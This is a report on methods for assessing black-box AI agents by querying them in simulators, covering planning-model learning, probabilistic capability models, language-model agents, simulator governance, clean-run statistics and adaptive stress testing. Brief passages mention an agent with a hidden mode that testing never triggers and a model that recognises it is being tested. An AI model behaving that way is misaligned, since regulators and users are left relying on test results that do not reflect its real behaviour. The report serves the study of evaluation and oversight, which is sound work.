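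Some of the interrogation algorithm's advantage reflects the limits of FAMA in particular. Verma and colleagues do not report giving FAMA the runs that the algorithm chose, which would have shown how much of the advantage came from the choice of runs.

Choosing which situations to test should also help more generally, because records of past behaviour can mislead. Verma and Srivastava describe a truck whose recorded trips all began at depots painted blue. A program that has only the records may conclude that the truck must start from a blue depot. An assessor who controls the starting state can check this by placing the truck at a red depot and ordering it to drive off. Records can also leave out a real restriction. If every recorded trip stayed within one city, the program can't tell from the records whether the truck can drive to another.

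Verma and Srivastava prove, under the same assumptions as before, that interrogation recovers exactly the cause-and-effect relations in the agent's true model. In practice, the set of starting states has to include a red depot. A county that relied on the maker's logs of past deliveries would have the same limits as the passive learner, however many logs it received.

### Sokoban and Doors

In Doors, a player collects keys to get through locked rooms. Like Sokoban, it has a simple grid and objects that are easy to tell apart by colour. Marpally assumed that the image classifiers never made a mistake. He also helped the algorithm slightly by filling in some statements that the games use only to draw the picture.

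In Doors, the algorithm needed a surprising 252 queries on average to decide 40 items, more than six per item. Verma and colleagues write that the number of queries required is at most proportional to the number of items, and add that in their experiments "we never generate so many queries". The algorithm did use fewer queries than there were items in the ten competition domains, and only slightly fewer in Sokoban.

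The mathematical claim can still hold, because "proportional" allows for a constant multiplier. Each item produces three pairs of copies, and each pair may need its own query, but that accounts for only 120 queries for 40 items. The rest must have come from rounds in which several partial models remained, or from extra runs to explain failed queries. Neither the 2021 paper nor Marpally's thesis breaks the number down. Failed queries seem the likelier explanation, since failures are harder to resolve when the simulator rejects impossible states. If so, an assessor cannot estimate how many queries an interrogation will need from the size of the vocabulary alone, and would have to run a pilot to see how often queries fail.

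Marpally then tested four video games in which the agent's basic actions are key presses. The number of queries was between 71 and 90 per cent of the number of items, but the totals were much larger. One 64-square map of a cooking game took 11,115 queries. His software described every square separately, so the work grew with the size of the map. The games had no hidden rulebook to compare the results with, so he checked that each learned model could reproduce the recorded runs from which the software had derived the list of actions. That is a weak test, because a model can fit those runs and still be wrong about situations that never occurred in them.

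His Sokoban and Doors set-up also records a failure whenever the state looks the same after an instruction as before. This is reasonable in a puzzle where every successful move changes the board. But if a delivery robot is told to wait at the kerb and does so, everything the vocabulary describes may stay the same, and the assessor would record that the robot cannot wait. An assessor of delivery robots would need a separate signal that the robot had carried out an instruction.

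### What earlier theory says about such tests

The mathematics of identifying a machine from its responses goes back to at least 1956, when Edward Moore analysed machines with a finite number of internal states that an experimenter could access only as black boxes. Two states are *indistinguishable* if every possible series of inputs produces the same outputs from both. No black-box test can tell them apart, and for most purposes nobody needs to. The two surviving models of the truck are a similar case, because they differ only in a situation that cannot arise.

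Moore also proved the less obvious result that there is a machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, yet no single experiment can establish which state the machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text from the University of Auckland, compares this to the uncertainty principle in physics. The problem arises because testing changes the machine. Suppose three states, A, B and C, look the same from outside. Pressing the left button sends A and C to the same new state, after which no test can show which of the two the machine started in. Pressing the right button does the same to A and B. The experimenter has to press one button first, and either choice makes one pair of starting states impossible to tell apart.

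The Arizona State method avoids this problem because the assessor chooses the starting state and can set it up again for the next query. It can press the left button, restore the starting state, and press the right one. But if the robot has memory that the simulator does not reset, the assessor faces Moore's difficulty again.

A second line of theory concerns how to choose the questions. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed how to learn a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. Her algorithm puts two kinds of question to a "teacher", as the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explain. With a *membership query*, the learner finds out whether the machine accepts a particular string. This resembles a plan-outcome query, since anyone who can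 run the machine can answer it. With an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete model, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which the model and the machine disagree. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared these with other kinds of question, such as whether the machine accepts everything the proposed model accepts.

Equivalence queries are a problem for an outside assessor because only someone who knows the true model can answer them reliably. For a commercial robot, that would be the developer, if anyone, so the assessor would again be relying on the developer's word. Doing without these queries is hard, however, because any finite set of answers to membership queries fits infinitely many automata. Until someone enters the right code, a lock that opens to one ten-digit code behaves exactly like a lock that never opens, and there are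 ten billion codes to try.

Verma and Srivastava consider it an advantage that their algorithm needs no equivalence queries. It doesn't need them because its assumptions leave only a finite number of models to consider. It assumes that the agent's response depends only on the current state as the vocabulary describes it. A lock that keeps track of the digits entered so far violates this assumption unless the vocabulary includes a statement about them. So does a robot with a hidden mode that a particular series of earlier instructions switches on. The algorithm could question such a robot without ever triggering the mode, finish normally and return a model that agrees with every answer it received.

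## Uncertain outcomes, changing agents and language-model agents

The 2021 algorithm suits an agent whose developer lists every instruction, whose software never changes, and whose instructions each have one predictable result. Few commercial agents meet all three conditions. Between 2022 and 2025, the Arizona State researchers published four extensions, each of which drops one or two of them.

### Capabilities the developer has not listed

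What an agent can do in the *Zelda* game depends on its planning software as well as its instructions, so two agents with the same five keys can play very differently. Verma and colleagues' 2022 capability-discovery method therefore works from records of the agent's play. The method rewrites each recorded state in the assessor's vocabulary and deletes repeats. Many frames of fighting the monster Ganon can reduce to a single change, from "Ganon is alive and next to the player" to "Ganon is dead and the square is empty". The method stores this change as a possible capability, with the statements that changed as its provisional effects. It also replaces names with placeholders, so that defeating monsters in different squares counts as the same capability.

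The software then looks for the preconditions by elimination, as in the 2021 algorithm. The agent accepts only game states as goals, not commands such as "defeat the monster", so the software turns each query into a series of target states, called *waypoints*, and tests whether the agent can get from each one to the next. For example, to test whether the monster, Ganon, has to be alive, it starts the agent next to a live Ganon and sets a target state without Ganon. If the agent gets there, the software rejects the model in which Ganon must already be dead.

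Verma and colleagues prove that the method eventually finds every capability the vocabulary can express, as long as the random records continue and each capability has some chance of appearing in them. An assessment of limited length can still miss a rare capability, such as a staff-only override mode.

The proof also assumes that the agent can move between any two simulator states that look the same in the vocabulary. This assumption can easily fail. If the vocabulary has no term for the battery, a robot with a full battery looks the same as one with a flat battery, but the one with the flat battery cannot drive to a charger.

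The experiments tested the method on two kinds of game-playing agent. One kind searched for a route to each waypoint, and the other followed a fixed, hand-written policy. The fixed-policy agents needed more queries in almost every case because their usual route often missed the waypoints. A "no" result for such an agent means that its policy doesn't lead to the target state, even if the same machine could get there with different software. A user needs to know what the current policy does, but a regulator may also want to know what the machine could do after an update.

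### Whether people understand the descriptions

Verma and colleagues tested the descriptions on 108 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half read descriptions of the keystrokes, and the other half read descriptions of six learned capabilities. Each participant then saw five pairs of pictures of the game and had to choose, from five options, the sequence that would lead from the first picture to the second.

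After discarding unreliable responses, the researchers had 41 participants left in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. The capability group gave more correct answers. It also answered faster, and the time difference was statistically significant for all five questions.

The study compared the learned descriptions with a weak alternative, since few people would choose to plan a game in single keystrokes. An ordinary instruction manual would have been a harder test. The questions also covered only how the agent could reach a given result. A customer worried about safety needs to recognise situations in which the agent will fail, which the study did not test.

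### Reassessing an agent after an update

A robot's software may change every few weeks, and repeating a full interrogation each time would take a lot of work. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* describes a method that takes less work because it starts with the old description of the agent and works out which parts to check again.

In the example, a planetary rover could collect a rock sample whenever its battery was at least half full, but after an update it needs a full battery. Mission planners who don't know about the change would plan trips that fail.

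New abilities are fairly easy to detect. If a record shows the rover taking a sample with a nearly empty battery, this contradicts the old description, so the software marks the battery condition for checking.

Lost abilities are harder to detect because the agent's successes don't reveal them. Every sample that the updated rover takes with a full battery also fits the old description. The method therefore puts the agent in an "optimal" planning mode, in which it always takes the shortest route to its goal. For example, the old description says that a rover with a half-full battery can sample the rock beside it in one step. If the rover recharges first and needs two steps, it must have lost some ability. The software finds the first instruction at which the old plan and the observed one differ, in this case the sampling instruction, and marks everything in that instruction's entry for checking.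 It then questions the agent about the marked items only.

In the experiments, the agent followed the rules of a standard planning domain, and the "old description" was a randomly altered copy of those rules. The software received one record of ten steps. The table gives the average number of queries when half the items had changed. For the 2021 algorithm, it shows how many queries the algorithm needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

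| Domain | 2021 algorithm | Differential assessment | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 15 | 6.5 | 57% |
| Miconic | 32 | 7.7 | 76% |
| Satellite | 34 | 9 | 74% |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 11.4 | 72% |
| Termes | 115 | 27 | 77% |
| Rovers | 316 | 61 | 81% |

The saving reduces accuracy. The 2021 algorithm recovers the complete model, whereas differential assessment can stop with errors because it checks an item only if something in the record points to a change. Otherwise it keeps the old entry, even if that entry is now wrong. When more than half the items had changed, it still got at least 70 per cent of them right in five of the six domains.

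A regulator could use the method to decide what to retest after an update, but should treat every item as out of date until somebody retests it. The research leaves open how large a change has to be before starting again makes more sense.

A conventional planning program may have an optimal planning mode, which makes it find the shortest plan, but an agent built on a language model generally does not. Without this mode, the method can miss lost abilities, such as a delivery robot's ability to yield to ambulances, and these losses may be the changes that matter most for safety.

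### Actions with uncertain outcomes

The 2023 method, Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE), drops the assumption that an instruction always has the same result. Verma and colleagues illustrate it with the café robot's pick-up instruction. The full entry is:

- Preconditions: the arm is empty, the battery is charged, and the robot and the item are at the same location
- Outcome with probability 0.7: the robot is holding the item
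- Outcome with probability 0.2: the battery is no longer charged
- Outcome with probability 0.1: nothing changes

Elimination alone cannot recover this probability, because it can take infinitely many values, which would leave infinitely many models to reject. QACE therefore works in two stages. It first ignores the probabilities and finds the preconditions and the set of possible outcomes. The planner looks for a policy that is certain to reach a point where two candidate models disagree, whichever outcomes occur along the way. The robot runs this policy several times from the same starting state.

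Repeating a query matters because a single failure is ambiguous. If the robot is told to pick up a can and nothing happens, a precondition may be missing, or this may be one of the 10 per cent of attempts that fail by chance. In the experiments, the robot made five attempts per query. The probability that all five would fail by chance is 0.1 to the power 5, or one in 100,000. For a robot that does nothing half the time, the probability would be one in 32, so the assessor would need more attempts.

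In the second stage, QACE estimates each probability by counting:

estimated probability of an outcome = number of times it occurred / number of times the robot carried out the instruction

Suppose the records contain 200 pick-up attempts. In 138 of them the robot ended up holding the item, in 43 it lost its charge, and in 19 nothing changed. The estimated probabilities are 0.69, 0.215 and 0.095. The 95 per cent margin of error on the first is about six percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 8,000 attempts.

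Verma and colleagues calculate that the queries yield at least 2 × (number of statements) × (attempts per query) records for each instruction. For the pick-up, with five statements and five attempts per query, this gives 50 records and a margin of about 13 points. That is enough to tell a reliable robot from a poor one, but not to find rare accidents. An outcome that occurs once in 100 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in 50 attempts.

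A user can calculate the robot's chances of success from the finished entry. If the robot tries again whenever nothing happens, it will end up holding the item with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78 per cent, and otherwise lose its charge. If it has to collect three cans and only picking up can drain the battery, its chance of finishing on one charge is about 47 per cent.

These sums assume that 0.7 applies to every item. If the robot picks up cans 95 per cent of the time and plates 45 per cent of the time, an assessor who tests equal numbers of each will also get 0.7. That figure would be too high for a café that serves only on plates. The assessor can avoid this only by including a statement that separates cans from plates.

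### Five agents and a baseline

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents:

- a café robot that serves food and clears tables
- a warehouse robot that stacks boxes and sometimes destroys them
- a driving agent that can get a flat tyre on any trip and can repair it only at certain locations
- a first-responder robot that treats victims, who recover with different probabilities on site and in hospital
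- an agent that controls several elevators in one building.

They measured error by *variational distance*, the average gap between the true probability of a result and the probability the learned model gives it:

δ = (1/|D|) · Σ |P_true(s′ | s, c) − P_model(s′ | s, c)|

Here D is a set of test cases in which the agent uses capability c in state s and ends up in state s′. QACE's final error was close to zero for all five agents. The café robot provides the best evidence, because its software worked with continuous positions and angles rather than a ready-made list of preconditions and effects. However, the rules for recognising statements came from the robot's own planning system, so the vocabulary was likely to suit it.

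The baseline was GLIB, a program by Chitnis and colleagues that learns by setting the agent distant goals and watching it try to reach them. One version, GLIB-G, learns rules about particular objects, and another, GLIB-L, learns general rules. The café robot's software was incompatible with GLIB, so the comparison covered four agents. With each of them, QACE needed at most 4 per cent of the samples that GLIB-G used to reach the error at which it stopped improving. All the programs learned from one problem with at most seven objects, and Verma and colleagues tested the learned models on problems with twice as many.

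QACE also finished much sooner with three of the four agents, but GLIB did slightly better with the warehouse robot. Verma and colleagues explain that this robot has only two capabilities, one of which is fully predictable, so GLIB could learn them from a few observations. However, their appendix lists four capabilities for the warehouse robot and two for the driving agent, one of which, changing a tyre, always works. The explanation may therefore describe the wrong agent, though careful questioning plausibly brings little benefit when there is little to learn.

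The error scores in the direct comparison can rank the programs, but they don't give the share of wrong predictions that better learning could remove. Because GLIB's rules don't fit the formula above, the researchers drew one random result from the learned model for each of 3,500 test cases and counted how often it differed from the recorded result. Even a perfect model scores badly on this measure if the agent is unpredictable. For the café robot's pick-up, two independent draws from the true probabilities would differ 46 per cent of the time.

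### Optimistic and pessimistic models

QACE still needs a list of capabilities, and it can describe only preconditions that must all hold at once. Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML), which Bramblett and colleagues published in December 2025, removes both limitations. Its descriptions can include "or", and they can give the same capability different outcomes in different situations.

One example is a robot told to clean a room. If it has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or already at the charger, the room ends up clean with the battery flat half the time, clean with the robot at the charger a quarter of the time, and still dirty with the battery flat a quarter of the time.

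PCML keeps two models of the agent. In the *pessimistic* model, a rule applies only where the assessor has seen it hold. In the *optimistic* model, it also applies wherever the assessor has not seen something else happen. Suppose the assessor has seen the robot clean the room with a charged battery but has never tried it with a flat battery at the charger. Only the optimistic model allows for success there, so testing that situation would be informative.

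The software finds such tests by *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method also used in game-playing programs. It simulates many sequences of capabilities on both models, without involving the agent, and explores further where the predictions differ. At each step it chooses the capability c with the highest value of

Q(s, c) + κ · √( ln N(s) / N(s, c) )

Q(s, c) is the disagreement the search has found so far after using c in state s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, c) is the number of times the search chose c there, and κ is a constant, set to √2. The second term is large for capabilities the search has rarely tried, so the search doesn't keep returning to the first promising sequence.

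The agent then carries out the chosen sequence 25 times, and the software updates both models. It stops when time runs out or when 20 queries in a row have added nothing new. It returns the pessimistic model, which is safer because it makes no predictions about untested situations.

Bramblett and colleagues prove that if the two models agree and every possible effect has appeared in the data, the model correctly describes which outcomes are possible. The probabilities become exact only with unlimited samples. As before, the vocabulary must be able to express the agent's true behaviour.

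### Tests on language-model agents

Three of the agents used language models to choose their actions. GPT-4.1-mini moved through MiniGrid, a seven-by-seven grid with locked doors, a key and lava. Llama-3.1-8B controlled SayCan, a simulated robot arm with four blocks and a cup. Phi-4 chose each move from pictures of three blocks. Bramblett and colleagues also tested an agent trained by trial and error in the cooking game Overcooked, and LAO*, a conventional planning program.

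They compared PCML with a program that built its models in the same way but chose its tests at random. They measured how far each learned model's predictions were from the frequencies observed in 1,000 separate episodes of the agent's behaviour. PCML's error was about 60 per cent lower than random testing's in MiniGrid and Overcooked, and about 20 per cent lower in SayCan. In a toy-block domain with the planning program, random testing needed 19 times as many executions as PCML to reach the same error.

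The small gain in SayCan matters because many language-model agents are erratic. When an agent responds to the same request in many different ways, a carefully chosen query reveals less about it. Similarly, with the image-based block agent, PCML learned quickly at first and then levelled off.

The learned models revealed some odd limits:

| Agent | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini in MiniGrid | Go to the north-west | Succeeded 10% of the time, and picked up a key and opened a door it did not need |
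| GPT-4.1-mini in MiniGrid | Fetch the blue key from the south-west | Succeeded 80% of the time from the north-west, but failed when it started near the key |
| Llama-3.1-8B in SayCan | Put the green block on the yellow block | Succeeded about 6% of the time, and picked up a whole tower 40% of the time |
| LAO* planner | Put down block A | Always used block C if it was clear, and otherwise block B |

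A human tester is very unlikely to have guessed that the agent could fetch the key from across the grid but not from nearby, which is a good argument for letting software choose the tests. The SayCan failures had a simpler cause. The robot's object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green one when they were close together.

The key example also shows why a description of such an agent can become very long. The 2021 algorithm could learn one rule for loading and apply it to every truck and package. Bramblett and colleagues got poor results when they tried to generalise this way, because the agent could pick up the key from some parts of the grid but not from others with the same connections. An assessor therefore has to test such places separately.

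The planner may be able to put block A on B while C is clear, yet never do so. Bramblett and colleagues describe distinguishing such preferences from real limits as an open challenge. A regulator who mistook a preference for a limit could approve an agent whose habits might change with the next update.

The error figures also exclude rules under which the agent failed to achieve its objective, so they are weak evidence of how well PCML predicts failure. Stronger language models are now available, and the success rates in the table apply only to the agents tested. The tests do show that the method works on an agent whose decisions come from a language model, which tests of the earlier versions had not shown.

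### Language models as interrogators

A language model can also be used to generate the questions for assessing an agent. The Arizona State methods rely on planners and tree search, which need formal models to compare. A language model can produce explanations and tests in ordinary words, though it may not do this well.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave GPT-4o three kinds of hidden system to work out: short programs that turn a list of numbers into one number, rules that generate strings of letters, and an equation from economics. When GPT-4o received only randomly chosen examples, it stopped improving after about ten. A Bayesian program, which updates the probability of each possible explanation as evidence arrives, kept improving with up to 100 examples.

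GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries, and it kept improving as it asked more. It did worse when given the results of those queries as ready-made examples than when it chose the queries itself. Part of the benefit therefore came from forming a hypothesis and testing it, not just from having better data.

This matters for a regulator who has a language model read a developer's test logs. Even if the tests were well chosen, the model may learn less from the logs than from running its own tests.

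Geng and colleagues also had human experts examine 20 failures for each kind of system. GPT-4o had invented needlessly complicated explanations in 17 of the failures with programs, and had ignored available evidence in 16 of those with the equation. An assessor using GPT-4o could have ended up with a convincing description that the answers did not support.

A smaller experiment also suggests that being able to choose tests helps. In *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026), a system had to find which factor caused a given result. It never needed more than six calls to a language model when it could change the factors itself, but sometimes needed 15 or 16 when it could only watch them change at random.

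The results for newer models vary widely. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. The player can test any combination of four objects, and must work out which ones matter and whether the machine needs *all* of them or *any* of them. The "all" version resembles the search for preconditions, because the café robot needs both an empty arm and a charged battery. The table gives the share of trials in which the player got both the objects and the rule right.

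| Player | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4% | 46% |
| Human adults | 67% | 94% |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that language models "do not consistently gain" from choosing their own tests and still lag behind the best humans. Both conclusions count less against the models than they seem to. The model chose its own tests in all 288 language-model trials, so there was no passive condition against which to measure a gain. The "top" humans were defined as those who got everything right, and GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules.

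GPT-5 was less efficient, however. There are 32 possible combinations of objects and rule, and a test with two possible results can at best halve them, so even a perfect interrogator needs at least five tests in the worst case. In its successful "all" trials, GPT-5 used about ten, though there are only 16 combinations of objects to test. This hardly matters with four objects, but with 40 there would be far too many combinations for an interrogator to test most of them.

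In one task of *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini scored above zero on ten of eleven easy hidden systems but on only four of nine hard ones. Current models are much stronger, so this result is a poor guide to what they can do.

The practical side looks easier. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) describes a system where one agent writes the commands for a simulator, another program runs them, and a third component interprets the resulting plots. If a command fails, the first agent receives the error message and tries again. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model designs experiments and builds a model from the results, and the software then scores the model's predictions on held-out queries. This check is useful, and a regulator could require it of any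 interrogator, human or artificial.

The effort of creating the tests also matters. *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (2026) considers an evaluator who has to decide which of several candidate language models is behind an interface. Before choosing the next question, the evaluator has to decide which test environments to build, and each takes a one-time effort even if it is rarely used. The Arizona State papers count queries and seconds but not the work of building the simulator and the vocabulary. For a delivery robot, this work could easily take more effort than the queries.

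The best approach for now is probably to use a language model to suggest statements and situations that a planner would never consider, and an elimination algorithm to decide which explanations to reject. The assessor would keep the planner's guarantees, and a bad suggestion would waste queries but would not add a false entry to the description.

### Vocabulary, hidden state and size

All four extensions still require someone to supply the vocabulary. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) shows how a language model might help. The study recorded 20 runs of a language-model agent on each of 12 security-testing tasks. A language model sorted the agent's actions and the responses into categories, and a learning algorithm turned the sequences into a diagram with the probability of each next step. In one task, the diagram showed that when the agent already had the information it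 needed, it went straight to a solution only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise took extra steps first.

This method removes most of the manual work, but the assessor loses a safeguard of the Arizona State methods, where anyone can check the fixed rule behind each statement. In ATLAS, a language model assigns the categories, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the same model for this as for the agent. ATLAS also learns from recorded runs without choosing new tests, so it has the limits of any passive learner.

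The methods also assume that the assessor can see everything in the environment that affects the result. The effect of anything hidden will look like chance. Suppose a robot always yields to ambulances in its first hour of operation and never afterwards, because of a memory fault. If half the tests fall in the first hour and no statement mentions running time, the description will give a 50 per cent chance of yielding, although the robot's behaviour is completely predictable. Language-model agents are especially prone to this problem because their next action can depend on everything in the conversation so far. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) is part of the research on environments with hidden state, but none of the four extensions covers such environments.

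The test environments were also small. QACE's largest agents had 12 or 13 statements and ten capabilities, and PCML recorded the MiniGrid agent's position only by quadrant. Larger environments are a particular problem for PCML because its pessimistic model covers only situations that the assessor has tried. Twenty true-or-false statements allow 1,048,576 situations, so testing a single capability 25 times in each would take more than 26 million runs. Many of these situations could never occur, but describing a pavement with people, kerbs and traffic would take far more than twenty statements. A county would have to choose the few that matter most for safety and test those thoroughly, and the resulting probabilities would be averages over everything it left out.

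## Third-party simulators and how far their results can be trusted

All of these methods treat what happens in the simulator as the agent's answer, so whoever controls the simulator can alter the result without changing the agent. The Arizona State papers don't specify who should control it. In their 2023 paper, Verma and colleagues listed this as a limitation, because users may not have direct access to a simulator. A regulator would have to choose between the developer's simulator, an independent one and its own.

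### Who builds and runs the simulator

Using the developer's own simulator takes the least work for everybody. The agent already runs in it, and the developer has probably spent years making it resemble the places where the agent will operate. But the developer also sets the friction of wet pavement, the noise in camera images and the habits of simulated pedestrians. A small change to any of these can turn a failure into a pass, even if nobody is dishonest. Engineers who adjust an agent and its simulator together can end up with an agent that does well partly because of the simulator's quirks.

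An independent simulator avoids some of this. With CARLA, an open-source simulator for research on automated driving, anyone can read the code, and an assessor can test rival products on the same simulated streets. However, each developer has to write software that connects its agent to the simulator, and flaws in that software can make a good agent fail. A developer can also keep adjusting its agent on a public simulator until it passes. The assessor can make this harder by keeping the test scenarios secret.

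A regulator that runs its own simulator controls both the software and the scenarios. It needs engineers to build and update the simulator, and taxpayers or the companies under test have to pay them. Any mistake affects every product the regulator assesses, so developers would have good reason to ask how the simulator works, and the regulator could have to defend its own code.

| | Developer's simulator | Independent simulator | Regulator's simulator |
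|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bias the result | The developer, through the physics, the scenarios and the reporting | Whoever writes the scenarios or the connection to the agent, and developers who practise on the public version | The regulator, through outdated or one-sided scenarios |
| Who pays | The developer | Sponsors for the simulator, the developer for the connection, the assessor for the scenarios | Taxpayers or the companies under test |
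| What the developer must share | Enough about the simulator for an outsider to check it | A copy of the agent that runs elsewhere, or a remote connection to it | The same as for an independent simulator |

Where the agent is tested affects how a developer can protect its trade secrets. A developer who keeps the agent on its own premises has to be more open about the simulator, because the results are of little use if no outsider can check how the simulator produced them. If it instead sends the agent out, it can keep its simulator private but has to protect the copy of the agent.

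### Test environments for language-model agents

If an agent works on a computer, the test environment can be another computer. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute runs such tests. It writes them in Inspect, an open-source framework it built for itself and other evaluators. To test an agent, it surrounds the language model with "scaffolding", which consists of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. Many of the tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The software can score these automatically because the agent either finds the text or doesn't.

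This arrangement combines features of a regulator's simulator and an independent one. A government body builds the tests, but anyone can inspect and use the framework.

The scaffolding is a possible source of bias that driving simulators don't have. If the institute's scaffolding is worse than what a determined user would build, the test will understate what the model can do. The institute tries to draw out more ability by varying the prompts, retraining the model for particular tasks and adding tools, but admits it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to reach the limit of what the model can do. If evaluators refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, they will overstate the model's ability, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

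A command typed on a test machine gives the same output as on any other machine with the same software, so the simulator doesn't have to approximate friction or camera noise, as one for robots does. The test usually lacks the surroundings of real use, such as staff who might notice an intrusion and colleagues who are using the same files. The environments in recent research are also small, ranging from the seven-by-seven grid that Bramblett and colleagues used in 2025 to the 12 security-testing tasks on which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded their agent in 2026. If a model can recognise a test, its results are harder to trust, and better scoring will not fix this.

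Time is also short when a company wants to release a model. The institute's pilot approach has three tiers:

| Tier | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Some manual work, new attack strategies and limited expert testing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, and possibly studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

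A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. This can fail when the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, because then nobody starts the more careful tests. The institute says it is an open scientific question whether the cheap tests can reliably replace the expensive ones. It also warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Models have changed a great deal since then, but it is still true that no set of automated tasks mirrors real use, which was one of the institute's reasons for caution.

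### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. An agent that fails with probability p on each run gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty clean runs show that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1 per cent. The same calculation gives the county's 2,995 clean crossings in the earlier example.

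The approximation doesn't work for very small n, but the exact formula does. One clean run rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. In expert testing of language models, evaluators usually try each scenario only once, according to the AI Security Institute. A pass in such a test is therefore very weak evidence, although the test can still reveal a problem.

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the assessor needs over 50% more runs to support the same claim.

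In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to drive automated cars about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. The company would update the software many times during the test, and somebody would have to decide after each update whether the earlier miles still counted.

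Simulation looks attractive by comparison. If a company ran 1,000 copies of a simulator, each at ten times normal speed, the same 275 million miles would take about 46 days. It could repeat the test for every update without putting anyone in danger.

The 3/n rule holds only if the runs are independent, situations come up in the simulator about as often as they do on the road, and the simulated outcome matches what would really have happened. Even then, random simulation is inefficient because almost all driving is uneventful, so an assessor who wants to know how a system fails needs a way to reach the failures faster.

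### Searching for rare failures

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, replace random sampling with a search program that acts as the system's opponent. The program doesn't control the system under test. It controls the *disturbances*, meaning everything in the environment that varies by chance, such as the wind or the behaviour of other drivers. The procedure goes as follows:

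1. Define the failure, and choose a *miss distance* that measures how close a run came to it.
2. Give each possible disturbance a probability, based on data or expert knowledge.
3. At each time step, let the search program choose a disturbance, and let the system react as it normally would.
4. Score the completed run.
5. Repeat many times, returning more often to choices that led to high scores.
6. Report the run with the highest score.

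The score of a run is

Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + R, if the run ends in a failure
Σ log p(x_t | s_t) − d, if it does not

Here x_t is the disturbance at time t, s_t is the state of the simulator, R is a fixed bonus for reaching a failure, and d is the miss distance. The miss distance lets the search program rank a near miss above an uneventful run, so it can improve before it has found any failure.

The sum of logarithms makes the program favour likely events. Without it, the program would return absurd results, because almost any car will crash if another driver swerves into it at the last moment. Suppose the program finds two ways to make the pavement robot block an ambulance. In the first, a parked van hides the ambulance (a probability of 1 in 50) and traffic noise drowns out the siren (1 in 10). The combined probability is 1 in 500, and the logarithms add up to about −6. In the second, three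 pedestrians step in front of the robot in the same second, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the logarithms add up to about −21. The program reports the first, which is the more useful result for a safety engineer.

None of this requires access to the system's internals or the simulator's full state. In the version for closed simulators, the search program supplies only a *seed*, a number that determines the simulator's next random choices. The same series of seeds always produces the same run, so the program can return to an interesting moment by replaying the seeds from the start.

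The simulator must report three things at each step: the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. For this reason, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, a 2020 study that applied the method to the computers that predict an aircraft's path, calls the simulator a "gray box" and the system a black box. It also notes that some versions of the problem need full access to the environment. A developer who lends an assessor its simulator would have to provide these three outputs.

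Replaying a run also works only if every random choice depends on the seed. This is easy to arrange for a program that runs inside the simulator. But a language model accessed over the internet may make random choices on the developer's servers, so the same seed could lead to a different run.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The FAA gave the researchers each prototype as a compiled program. The researchers could start the program and move it forward in time, but could not see its internal state.

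A failure meant two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions and the pilots' manoeuvres came from a statistical model based on radar data from across US airspace. The search program chose among these manoeuvres, but when the system gave a vertical instruction, the pilots followed it after a delay.

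| Test | Starting situations | Simulated runs for each | Situations with a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |

In a separate comparison on a laptop, the researchers gave the search program and ordinary random sampling the same computing time to find near-collisions in two-aircraft encounters. The search program found more as the time increased, while random sampling found none.

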